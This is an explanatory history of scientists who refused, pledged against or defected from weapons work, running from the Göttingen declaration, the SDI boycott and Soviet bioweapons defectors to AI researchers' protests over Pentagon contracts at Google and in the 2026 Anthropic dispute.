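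In 1972 much of Detrick became a center for the National Cancer Institute, which was looking for viruses that cause cancer. The center could use the site's laboratories and expertise in handling dangerous microbes, but it opened too late to employ many of the staff. Other scientists at Detrick continued military research on defenses against germ weapons, which remained legal. There is no full record of where everyone went, but microbiologists could use their skills in medicine and industry.

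### Why no defector came forward

The American program produced several public critics but no known defector comparable to Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, who left the Soviet program for the West. One likely reason is that a disillusioned American microbiologist could more easily resign, find another job and criticize the program at home. Rosebury faced threats and pressure for doing so, but he never needed another country's protection.

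An American defector would also have had less to reveal than a Soviet one. The US government admitted in January 1946 that its program existed, and by late 1968 Detrick's scientists had published 1,375 papers. The Soviet Union denied having a program and kept expanding it after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, so proof that the program existed was very valuable to Western governments.

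American scientists had secrets that Communist governments would have welcomed. During the Korean War, China and North Korea accused the United States of using germ weapons, which most historians now consider a fabrication. A defector from Detrick who supported the allegation would have been valuable propaganda. The absence of one suggests that few scientists there were both desperate to leave and sympathetic to the other side, though a spy could have stayed in place and never been caught.

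Scientists could leave the program easily, but its secrets were slow to come out. In 1950 a Navy ship sprayed bacteria over San Francisco Bay to see how a germ cloud would spread. The military considered the species harmless, but people in the city had not agreed to take part, and the public did not learn of the test until 1977.

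## Public pledges not to do weapons research, 1957 and 1985

Most of the scientists described so far made their decisions alone, and often in secret. But twice during the Cold War, large groups publicly announced in advance that they would not do a particular kind of weapons work. Such a pledge is easy to sign for scientists who have not been offered the work. Still, those who sign warn their government that it cannot count on them, and make it embarrassing for themselves to give in later. The physicists who stayed away from the hydrogen bomb in 1950 had made no such promise to one another, and the most important of them were working on it within months.

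### The Göttingen declaration

In 1956 West Germans began arguing about whether their new army should have tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against troops on a battlefield. Several nuclear physicists who advised the government, including Otto Hahn and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, tried to talk the defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, out of the idea. They felt they had failed when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer publicly made light of such weapons on April 5, 1957, according to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*.

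A week later eighteen nuclear scientists published a reply, written mainly by Weizsäcker. They included Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, as well as Max Born, who had refused to work on the British bomb during the war. The *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957), available in English from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, warned that a tactical bomb was as destructive as any other atomic bomb and asked West Germany to give up nuclear weapons voluntarily. The scientists also promised to take no part in "the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons", and said they would go on working on the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

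Adenauer could not ignore such famous men in an election year, so on April 17 he met Hahn, Weizsäcker and the physicist Walther Gerlach in Bonn. The government agreed there that it would still not produce nuclear weapons and would encourage other European countries to do the same, according to Georg-August-Universität Göttingen's *Die Verantwortung der Wissenschaft in der Gesellschaft* (2017). This conceded very little, because West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons, and the 1957 dispute was about whether its army should use American ones.

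The declaration had more effect on the public. The opposition, the two main churches and the trade unions took it up, and a national protest movement followed in 1958. In May 1957 the executive of Adenauer's party heard about an unpublished poll in which 67% of respondents disagreed with the party over nuclear tests, according to minutes published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The speaker said the poll had not asked which party people preferred. Adenauer won the election that September with an absolute majority.

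West Germany never built a bomb, though its forces trained to use American ones under an arrangement called nuclear sharing. SoPos, a German political website, presents the lack of a German bomb as a defeat for the government's plans. The scientists probably deserve only a little credit, because West Germany's allies did not want it to have its own bomb either. VDW (2024), a German association of scientists, points out that the treaty that allowed Germany to reunify in 1990 made the renunciation permanent.

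The eighteen gave up almost nothing, since West Germany had no weapons program for them to refuse. They kept their posts and their reactor research. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, found that the consequences for them were mostly positive and that all of them became prominent. The pledge marked Weizsäcker's change from an ordinary professor to an internationally respected public figure. Lorenz also concluded that moral responsibility was only one of many motives, alongside strategy and science policy. This does not make the promise insincere. If the government had started a program, it would have had to do without eighteen of the country's best-known experts unless they publicly broke their word. It never started one, so nobody knows how many would have kept the promise.

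### The pledge against Star Wars money

In 1985 American scientists pledged to refuse research money that was actually available to them. Two years earlier President Reagan had asked them to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars, a program to research ways of shooting down ballistic missiles, partly from space. The administration wanted $26 billion for its first five years. One SDI office funded basic research at universities, and its recruiting drive in the spring of 1985 quickly drew about 3,000 inquiries.

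The office's director, James Ionson, gave the program's opponents their best argument in March, when he told university researchers that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and would "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program", according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. The president of MIT, Paul Gray, replied that his university "will not be so used", although its professors remained free to accept SDI money. Ionson later denied that his office existed partly to win support on campuses, which is hard to accept in full given his earlier remark. He called the idea "absolute garbage" in an interview shortly before he left the job, as Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*.

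In June 1985 David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began circulating a petition among the faculty. Physicists at the University of Illinois had a similar one, and the two campaigns merged. In the common text, reproduced by the American Physical Society, the signatories called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and argued that anyone who took part would lend it their institution's name. They pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", but did not promise to avoid other military research. They said they hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting the program.

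By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Support was strongest in some of the most eminent departments. At Princeton, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics signed, according to The Press's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985). In October 1985, the organizers said nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 top physics departments had signed, according to a Christian Science Monitor article quoted in the University of Auckland's *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. Over 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments where a British version circulated signed it, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

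The pledge was less popular among people whose skills SDI could most easily use. Physics Today reported in November 1985 that the head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the department's faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Those interested worked mainly on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. One Cornell engineer used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. A theoretical physicist who had never expected to apply for a contract gave up much less by signing than one of these engineers would have.

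Signing still carried some risk. Elliott Lieb, a professor of physics and mathematics at Princeton, thought refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers, because other funds were getting scarce. But the signatories kept their university posts. They had pledged to refuse one kind of grant, and a professor's salary did not depend on it.

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories were in a weaker position because they rarely controlled their funding. For some, taking the pledge would have meant promising to resign. About a dozen scientists therefore organized a separate letter, *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which expressed "serious concerns" about SDI and asked Congress to limit it to exploratory research. The letter did not commit its signers to refuse any work. Technology workers who sign open letters to their employers today are in a similar position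 to those laboratory scientists.

### The response from SDI and its supporters

The program's managers admitted no difficulty in recruiting. Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said that only a small percentage of the country's technical and engineering community had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic anyway. He had an obvious interest in playing down the boycott, but his second point was a good one, because most of the money went to work that university physicists would not have done in any case.

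Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, said at his Senate confirmation hearing in July 1985 that he was not particularly interested in giving the department's money to anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". The signatories had volunteered to give up only missile defense money, but the Pentagon also paid for much unrelated research, and Hicks's position threatened that funding too. It is not clear whether officials acted on his statement.

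Some scientists defended the program. About 90 joined a group that thought it unscientific to oppose SDI so early, including John Wheeler, who had brought hydrogen bomb work to Princeton in 1951. Jack Ruina was deeply worried about SDI's goals but still objected to the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (Ruina), he urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. When most of a department has signed, a young researcher may find it awkward not to. Some opponents at Cornell had at first wanted to ban SDI research from campus, but they dropped the idea. A Cornell vice president believed they had come to see a ban as a dangerous precedent.

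### David Parnas and the untestable software

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, was an American citizen with a security clearance. He had advised the US Navy since the early 1970s and had led a project to rewrite a fighter jet's software. In May 1985 the SDI organization invited him to join a panel on the computers that would run a battle against incoming missiles. Panel members were paid $1,000 a day. He resigned on June 28, the first scientist hired by the program who is known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.

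He sent eight short essays with his letter and later published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He begins by contrasting software with most other engineering. A small change in conditions normally produces only a small change in how a bridge or an amplifier behaves, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. But a large program has an enormous number of possible states, and a tiny error in one of them can make the whole program fail. Programmers therefore make software reliable by using it, finding the errors and correcting them.

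Parnas thought SDI ruled this out. The programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack. They could not test the system under realistic conditions without a nuclear war, which would be over before they could correct anything. Parnas also considered artificial intelligence, mathematical proofs of correctness, and programs that write other programs, and concluded that none of them solved the problem. Even if the system happened to work, he wrote, nobody would "be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

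His objection was technical and, at that point, not directed at weapons work in general. He also complained of dishonesty. Several people had told him they knew the software was impossible but wanted the program to continue because it might pay for good research. He pointed out that taxpayers were paying because someone had offered them hope of a defense. He added that every member of the panel stood to profit if the program went on.

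The rest of the panel continued without Parnas and published its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), in December. It concluded that the necessary software could be built with technology that might exist within several years. It agreed with Parnas that software was the hardest part of the problem and that better programming methods alone would not solve it. It proposed designing the defense so that groups of weapons and sensors could fight with little central coordination. Each group would then need simpler software, and engineers could test small parts and infer how the full system would perform. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they needed only to stop enough warheads to make a Soviet planner unsure that an attack would succeed.

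The two sides debated at MIT that year. Bowyer (2002) analyzes the recording in *“Star Wars” Revisited* and judges that Parnas's argument was essentially correct and that Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, did not refute it. In Bowyer's simplified version, Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz replied "We can build it". Parnas's argument seems right for the shield Reagan had described, which had to work the first time against thousands of warheads. It is less decisive against the panel's more modest aim, because a defense that might fail can still deter an attacker who does not know whether it will.

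Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts at once, but he did not. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said that he no longer wanted military contracts from the United States. He would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, but he did not rule out work on other weapons. By then he had moved to Queen's University in Ontario, and that year a group of computer scientists gave him an award named after Norbert Wiener. Unlike Rotblat, he could explain at once why he had left, because everything the panel had discussed as a group was unclassified. He testified to a congressional committee in December 1985. His letter and essays also reached the White House and are listed in the files of Jack Matlock, an adviser on Soviet affairs (Ronald Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985)).

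### Whether the pledge worked

There is no good evidence that the boycott left SDI short of researchers. The program had thousands of inquiries, plenty of interested engineers, and contractors and national laboratories to do most of the work. While scientists were signing the pledge, SDI and the rest of the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of American physics research. Nobody seems to have counted how many signatories would otherwise have applied for SDI money, which would show how much talent the program lost.

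The organizers mainly wanted to change minds, and they partly succeeded. They made it much harder for officials to claim that scientists supported the program. But the pledge went further than many physicists wanted. Opponents of SDI commissioned a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, of whom 62% opposed deploying such a defense and 23% were in favor. Yet 77% approved of basic laboratory research on it, which was the kind of work the signatories were boycotting.

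In a CBS News and New York Times poll in January 1985, 62% of Americans said such a system could work. In November, after months of publicity about the petitions and Parnas, 58% still thought so, a drop small enough that it could be chance.

Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for in each of these years, and the scientists' opposition may have made it easier to cut his requests. But members of Congress also considered the budget deficit and existing arms treaties, so it is hard to say how much the pledge contributed. SDI's budget still grew, and work on missile defense continued after Reagan's presidency and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Bowyer cites an estimate that the United States had spent about $100 billion on missile defense by 2001.

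## Defectors from the Soviet biological weapons program, 1989 onward

Tens of thousands of Soviet scientists and technicians were working on biological weapons that their government denied having. They could not protest publicly, as American scientists were doing by refusing missile defense money. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, was the program's first known defector when he escaped to the West in 1989. Ken Alibek, a more senior official, reached the United States in 1992. Both told Western governments what they knew, then made new careers in biology in the West.

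### Biopreparat and its cover

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. At about the same time its leaders decided to expand their own germ weapons program, which dated from the 1920s and had drawn after the Second World War on the books of Theodor Rosebury, the American critic of germ warfare. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision partly to eminent biologists who wanted money for genetic engineering, in which the country had fallen behind, and were not particularly interested in weapons. They knew that the best way to get the money was to promise the army something new.

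Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in the early 1970s. It was nominally a civilian organization within the drug industry but took its orders from a secret directorate of the Soviet General Staff. Estimates of its size vary, partly because some cover the whole Soviet program. According to Urban's *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), Pasechnik put Biopreparat's staff in the 1980s at 25,000. The Los Angeles Times' *From bioweapons lab, a formula for peace* gives about 60,000 scientists and technicians for the whole program at its peak.

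Every secret activity had a cover story, known as a legend. Zilinskas (2006) explains in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that a local official who asked about a Biopreparat institute would be told that it was working on defenses against germ weapons and that the details were therefore secret. Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with a staff of 4,200, only about 30 people had the clearance to know that the research was offensive. The Manhattan Project had kept its workers ignorant in much the same way, but the Soviet government was also hiding that it had broken a treaty, so it classified germ weapons even more strictly than nuclear ones.

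Some of this ignorance may have been convenient. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, later scoffed that only a naive youngster could have failed to understand what the work was for. The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave people who did know a reason to carry on. All the former weapons scientists interviewed by Zilinskas and a colleague remembered compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States was secretly doing the same. Some found these briefings a crude appeal to patriotism, but hardly anyone in a closed laboratory could have checked the claim.

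### Vladimir Pasechnik's escape

In 1974 the authorities offered Pasechnik, a 37-year-old physicist who studied the biological uses of polymers, his own institute. Wright (2001) writes in *Vladimir Pasechnik* that the offer came with an unlimited budget and the freedom to recruit 400 of the best scientists, supposedly to help Soviet microbiology compete with the West.

Pasechnik grew suspicious when the army posted biological warfare officers to the institute. According to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), he continued at first because he thought the Soviet Union had to keep pace with the United States. When he stopped believing this, he tried to move the institute into medical research. The authorities refused to let him test a compound he had developed to treat cancer, and used it in weapons work instead. In his first interview, he told Urban that he defected out of "disgust" with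 the work and a desire to help stop it.

This account comes almost entirely from Pasechnik, and the obituaries that repeat it do not confirm it independently. The least convincing part is his statement that he learned only after defecting that the program broke a treaty, since he admitted that top-secret documents had shown him the program's aims years before. But Soviet citizens knew little about the treaty. *Pravda* had reported that it was in force without printing the articles containing the ban, so an institute director might not have known what his country had promised.

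Saxon (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*, reports that Pasechnik began planning his defection in 1988 but had never had permission to travel abroad. In 1989 he volunteered to complete a deal with a French maker of laboratory equipment, and the authorities let him go to Toulouse to sign the contracts. He evaded his KGB minder and went to the British embassy in Paris. Urban writes that he defected on a business trip to Britain, but the later accounts agree on Paris, though they give dates ranging from March to October.

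Pasechnik left behind his wife, Natasha, and the children, who could join him only later. After many months of questioning by British intelligence, he was finally able to do the sort of medical research he said he had wanted to do in Leningrad. He spent ten years at a Department of Health laboratory at Porton Down in Wiltshire, then founded Regma Biotechnologies to develop alternatives to conventional antibiotics, starting with a treatment for tuberculosis. In the autumn of 2001, after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, he offered the British government his research on the disease. He died of a stroke that November, aged 64.

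### Pressure on Gorbachev and Yeltsin

Western governments had suspected the Soviet Union of cheating since 1979, when 68 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but the real cause was a leak from a military laboratory. Pasechnik described a network that was about ten times larger than Western intelligence had thought. Wright notes that officials were cautious about his information at first because they knew so little about him.

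The United States and Britain protested to Moscow in May 1990 but kept the matter out of the newspapers to avoid embarrassing the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He denied that an offensive program existed. In 1991 the British prime minister, John Major, reportedly told him, "We've got the goods on you!" American and British experts visited several Biopreparat institutes that year, and their hosts lied to them about what they saw.

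In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and in April of that year he banned it. But in August the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that some of the work was continuing "covertly" and without Yeltsin's knowledge. In September Russia agreed to open its facilities to visitors from both countries. They visited civilian sites, but the Ministry of Defense never let them into its own biological institutes. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia withdrew the admission and again claimed that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

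In 1987, two years before Pasechnik left, Gorbachev approved a secret decree to scale back the program, and by 1991 the Soviet Union, which had funded it, was collapsing. Alibek therefore gave Pasechnik too much credit when he told interviewers that Pasechnik's disclosures had prompted Gorbachev to end the program. Pasechnik deserves more credit for the visits and the admission, because without him Western leaders would not have known which institutes to ask about.

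Pasechnik's institute stayed open after he left. In December 1992 Urban went there and met the new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, who insisted that the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons, although the Russian foreign ministry had already told the United Nations that it had. Another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe Sventitsky.

### Ken Alibek's resignation and flight

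Alibek, whose name was then Kanatjan Alibekov, was a Kazakh army doctor who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), is the main account of how he left. He does not claim early doubts. Soon after his promotion he helped plan how to load germs into long-range missiles aimed at Western cities, and he could not remember thinking at all about the millions of people the plan would have killed.

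In December 1991 Alibek visited the United States with a Soviet delegation to check whether the Americans were still making biological weapons. The delegation saw no sign that they were, but Biopreparat's director, Yury Kalinin, attached a summary to its report claiming that the visit had proved an American program existed. Alibek resigned from the army in January 1992 and from Biopreparat soon afterward. Kalinin told him that he was not allowed to leave and called him a traitor.

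Alibek found other work within weeks, as the Moscow representative of a Kazakh bank, negotiating oil sales. But his telephone began to click, and policemen outside his building wrote down when he came and went. In June 1992 he went to Kazakhstan for what he hoped was a job in military medicine. By his account, officials at the new country's defense ministry offered to make him a general if he would run a biological weapons directorate, and threatened him when he refused.

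A friend in the KGB then told Alibek, apparently as a joke, that he would never get permission to go abroad with his family. Alibek took it as a warning. Through a businesswoman in New York, he contacted a Pentagon official he had met in December. When he visited New York that September, the Americans urged him to stay and let them fetch his family later. He refused, went back to Moscow, and smuggled out his wife and three children a few weeks afterward. He has never revealed who helped him.

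Alibek may not have been a defector in the ordinary sense, because he had resigned months before he left Russia and was working in business. He escaped secretly mainly because the state would not have let his family leave openly. But he told another government about a secret program in exchange for its help, and in *Biohazard* he calls what he did "my defection". He adds that his real betrayal was breaking his oath as a doctor.

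Alibek answered questions from American officials in an office in Virginia nearly every weekday for a year. They wanted to know which laboratories and stockpiles Russia had closed, and had little interest in his opinions about what might happen next. He came to think they were underestimating the danger. In Moscow, investigators questioned nearly everyone he had worked with, and the friend who had warned him had to leave the KGB. Years later, a former colleague told Alibek that it would not be safe to return because Kalinin might have him killed. The warning was hearsay, but Alibek stayed away from Moscow.

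### The dispute over Alibek's claims

Alibek became well known in 1998, when he appeared on television and testified to Congress, and he published *Biohazard* the following year. He also went into business, and in 2007 the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* reported that, by his own count, he had won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or the organizations that hired him. James Saxton, a New Jersey congressman, helped steer some of the money to him. A former aide to Saxton lobbied for Alibek's company, and a former congressional staff member who had worked with Saxton became one of its directors.

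Some scientists were unimpressed by the research. Alibek wanted a single product that would protect against many germs. The head of the Pentagon's research agency, Anthony Tether, complained that mixing several drugs made it hard to tell which of them worked. After Saxton rebuked him at a hearing, Tether agreed to continue the funding, but only once Alibek had accepted experiments that Tether's staff designed. Some of the later results in mice were promising. In 2003 George Mason University in Virginia, where Alibek had been a professor since 2001, announced that he and a colleague had evidence that smallpox vaccination might protect people against HIV. Two leading medical journals had rejected the work, and by 2007 no published study had replicated it. Alibek also lent his name to pills sold online as a way to strengthen the immune system.

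He resigned from George Mason in August 2006. He said the university had asked him either to leave or to dissolve his company because the company was sharing in grant-funded research. The university declined to discuss the circumstances.

Alibek's warnings about other countries mattered more because they influenced policy. Thomas Monath, who led an expert group that advised the CIA, said that concern about smallpox in particular "was driven by Alibek". Alibek suggested that Iraq might have the virus, and in March 2003, as the American invasion began, he said he had no doubt that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Searchers found none, and when the *Los Angeles Times* asked him about this four years later, he replied that people needed to look for the traces.

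Philip Russell, a retired general who worked on smallpox defenses for the Bush administration, trusted Alibek's firsthand knowledge of Soviet anthrax production but found him "more fanciful than precise" on other subjects. When Russell pressed him, Alibek sometimes turned out to be repeating what he had heard from others. Russell's distinction is sensible. Alibek had supervised laboratories and factories, and Western visits later supported much of what he and Pasechnik said about them. But the Soviet Union did not tell even Biopreparat's managers how the General Staff meant to use the weapons. Alibek's account of the missile plan is therefore doubtful, and American intelligence did not believe such a weapon existed. He knew even less about Iraq or North Korea.

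Alibek also contradicted himself about Russia. In 1999 he wrote that much of the Soviet offensive program was still viable. In 2005 a Russian news agency quoted him as saying all work on biological weapons had stopped by the early 1990s. Charles Bailey, a former American biodefense official who had been Alibek's friend and business partner, said this made him reassess Alibek's earlier statements about threats around the world.

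Alibek had a financial reason to exaggerate, since a more frightening threat made his products more valuable, but this does not show that he was lying. He had worried about Russian research during his debriefing, before he had anything to sell, and after seventeen years in a huge hidden program he could easily have suspected other governments of hiding one. He also writes that he avoided approaches from South Korea, France and Israel, which would have paid well for his advice. He soon ran out of new facts, which was a problem for his American hosts, who after 1993 were paying mostly for his judgment.

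### Popov, Domaradskij and Mirzayanov

Sergei Popov, a biochemist, had headed a division at Vector and worked at another large Biopreparat institute, at Obolensk near Moscow. Like Alibek, he left Russia in 1992 and went into American biodefense research. Pasechnik, Alibek and Popov all found work that used their expertise from the weapons program. Biologists had this advantage over bomb designers because a country that has given up germ weapons still wants vaccines and drugs against them.

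Domaradskij stayed in Russia and published his memoirs there in 1995. An English version, *Biowarrior*, followed in 2003. He criticized the program's leaders and called the general who directed it for many years "our apologist for biological warfare". He also co-wrote a comic account of how KGB officers broke into a scientist's office safe and stole his handwritten research notes. Publishing was risky because Russian law allows prison sentences for revealing details of secret programs from before 1992. His case shows that a scientist could disclose a good deal without defecting, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

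Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, revealed in 1992 that Russia was still developing a new family of nerve agents, known as Novichok, although it was about to sign a treaty banning chemical weapons. The security ministry, the KGB's successor, arrested him for disclosing state secrets. Reformers in parliament got him out of prison after 11 days, but he remained under house arrest. In March 1993 the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a secret decree that retroactively made his disclosures a crime. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1994, and Mirzayanov later moved to the United States.

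Mirzayanov told newspapers, rather than a foreign government, about a program that was still running. Alibek had left the country before he talked, and Domaradskij wrote mainly about the past. The Russian state seems to have been least tolerant of someone who stayed in Russia and embarrassed it over current work, though one prosecution is weak evidence of a policy.

### The scientists who stayed

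Defectors from the program were rare. Alibek counted at least 25 former Soviet germ weapons specialists in the United States by the late 1990s. Most had probably just emigrated when the borders opened, but even if all 25 had defected, they would have been only one in a thousand of Biopreparat's employees. Nobody is known to have defected during Biopreparat's first fifteen years or so, when leaving was hardest.

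The scientists who stayed did not necessarily approve of the program. Most of the staff did not know what they were working on, and those who knew most could rarely travel. Pasechnik waited about a year for a single trip. The work also paid well. Alibek drew salaries as both a senior bureaucrat and a high-ranking officer, which together equaled a government minister's pay, and his family had privileges that few Soviet citizens had. Pasechnik remembered colleagues saying that they had "a high-paid job" and no reason to change it. Nobody knows how many others would have left if they had been able to take their families and find work abroad.

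### Paying former weapons scientists

Soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments began to worry that its scientists would go to Iran, Iraq or North Korea, whereas earlier they had worried about scientists who could not leave. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Some laboratories did not pay their staff for months, and Alibek knew of a leading researcher who sold flowers on a Moscow street to feed his family.

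In 1991 two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, created what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. It helped former Soviet states secure or destroy weapons, and along with other Western programs it paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. The International Science and Technology Center, which the State Department helped fund, gave them grants for this research. These programs were meant to give the scientists better alternatives at home so that they would not need to sell their knowledge elsewhere.

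Supporters' favorite example was Vector. More than a hundred Russian scientists, some of them from Vector, attended a biotechnology fair in Tehran in 1997, and Iranians visited the institute several times to propose exchanges. In 1998 the American program gave Vector a $1 million emergency grant for closer cooperation with the West. The journalist Judith Miller wrote in the Los Angeles Times that this money enabled the institute's director, Lev Sandakhchiev, to turn Iran down. Sandakhchiev might have done so anyway, but the United States also gained access to Vector and was able to confirm what the defectors had said. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) adds that the personal relationships formed through such projects may discourage scientists from helping hostile states.

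Paying people to stay in Russia could not prevent them from teaching. Parrish and Robinson (2000) point out that the danger had increasingly shifted from emigration to the training of foreigners at Russian institutions. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on national security grounds.

The best evidence on whether the grants worked comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). Deborah Ball, of the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied.

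About a fifth of respondents said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk by Ball, gives the figure as 21%. It was 12% among people who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not. These two figures imply an overall share of about 18 or 19%, so the summary may have combined slightly different counts. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Having worked on weapons made no difference.

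Ball concluded that "the programs work", which is plausible, but the survey cannot prove it because scientists did not receive grants at random. Those who won them may already have had better careers and more Western friends, which would also have made North Korea less attractive. The State Department's grant program paid for the survey, in effect funding its own evaluation. The atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the results leave out the people who knew most about nuclear weapons.

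The survey also asked only what people would consider doing, and far fewer seem to have gone. Investigators identified about ten or twelve Soviet biological weapons specialists who had gone to Iran, roughly half of them on short contracts and none from Biopreparat's main institutes. Others may have gone unnoticed, and Russia had restored travel restrictions on people who knew state secrets. Even so, most of the scientists who told a pollster they might work for a hostile state probably never came close to doing it.

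## AI researchers who refused or quit over military and classified work, 2018 to 2026

AI researchers who have objected to military contracts since 2018 have had much better job options than Russian weapons scientists in the 1990s, who sometimes could not find paid work at home. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, compares the AI researchers' job market to a professional sports draft, with rich laboratories offering athletes' salaries and enough equity to make some early employees billionaires.

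Most of these researchers worked for companies that sold general-purpose software, and they objected when the American military became a customer. They had never joined a weapons program, and as far as public accounts show, none of those who left held a classified job. Their cases are therefore better evidence of how people react to an employer's secret contract than of how they would respond if asked to do secret work themselves.

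### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone surveillance video, partly to help the military choose targets. Google worked on it as a contractor. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract.

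Google also published a set of AI principles that year, in which it promised not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It then dropped its bid for a separate $10 billion Pentagon contract. Few protests by scientists have changed an employer's policy so quickly, but it is hard to tell how much the resignations added to the petition's effect. The protest led Google to leave Maven, and the Pentagon continued the program with other contractors.

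The ban on weapons and surveillance work that Google employees won in 2018 did not last. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). In February 2025 Google removed the ban from its principles, which management could do without employees' agreement. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement. By that May, Google was offering its main AI model, Gemini, to customers working at the Top Secret level, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

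### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's existing Pentagon contract set limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which the company refused to give up. In late February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to drop the limits by 5 p.m. that Friday or he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that would discourage other businesses from using its products.

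A promise to stay within the law can still allow mass surveillance. Legal experts told Fortune that American agencies may legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which in practice can amount to mass surveillance. A company that agrees to any lawful use of its AI therefore agrees to this use as well.

After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon made the designation and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. Anthropic sued, and a judge called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

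Anthropic set conditions on its work for the Pentagon, as Robert Bacher had on his work at Los Alamos in 1943. Bacher won his terms partly because Oppenheimer had no good substitute for him, but the Pentagon had several for Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal on the day of the deadline. It claimed that its contract protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

### Petitions at Google and OpenAI

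Many employees of rival laboratories sided with Anthropic. Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. At Google DeepMind, the research scientist Alexander Turner wrote a separate petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a similar deal. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two.

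In March Dean also signed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed it, eight of them recruited by Turner. The New York Times reported that month that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because they remembered Maven, and the names on the brief made them worry that the company might back out again. Google and the Pentagon still reached a deal the following month.

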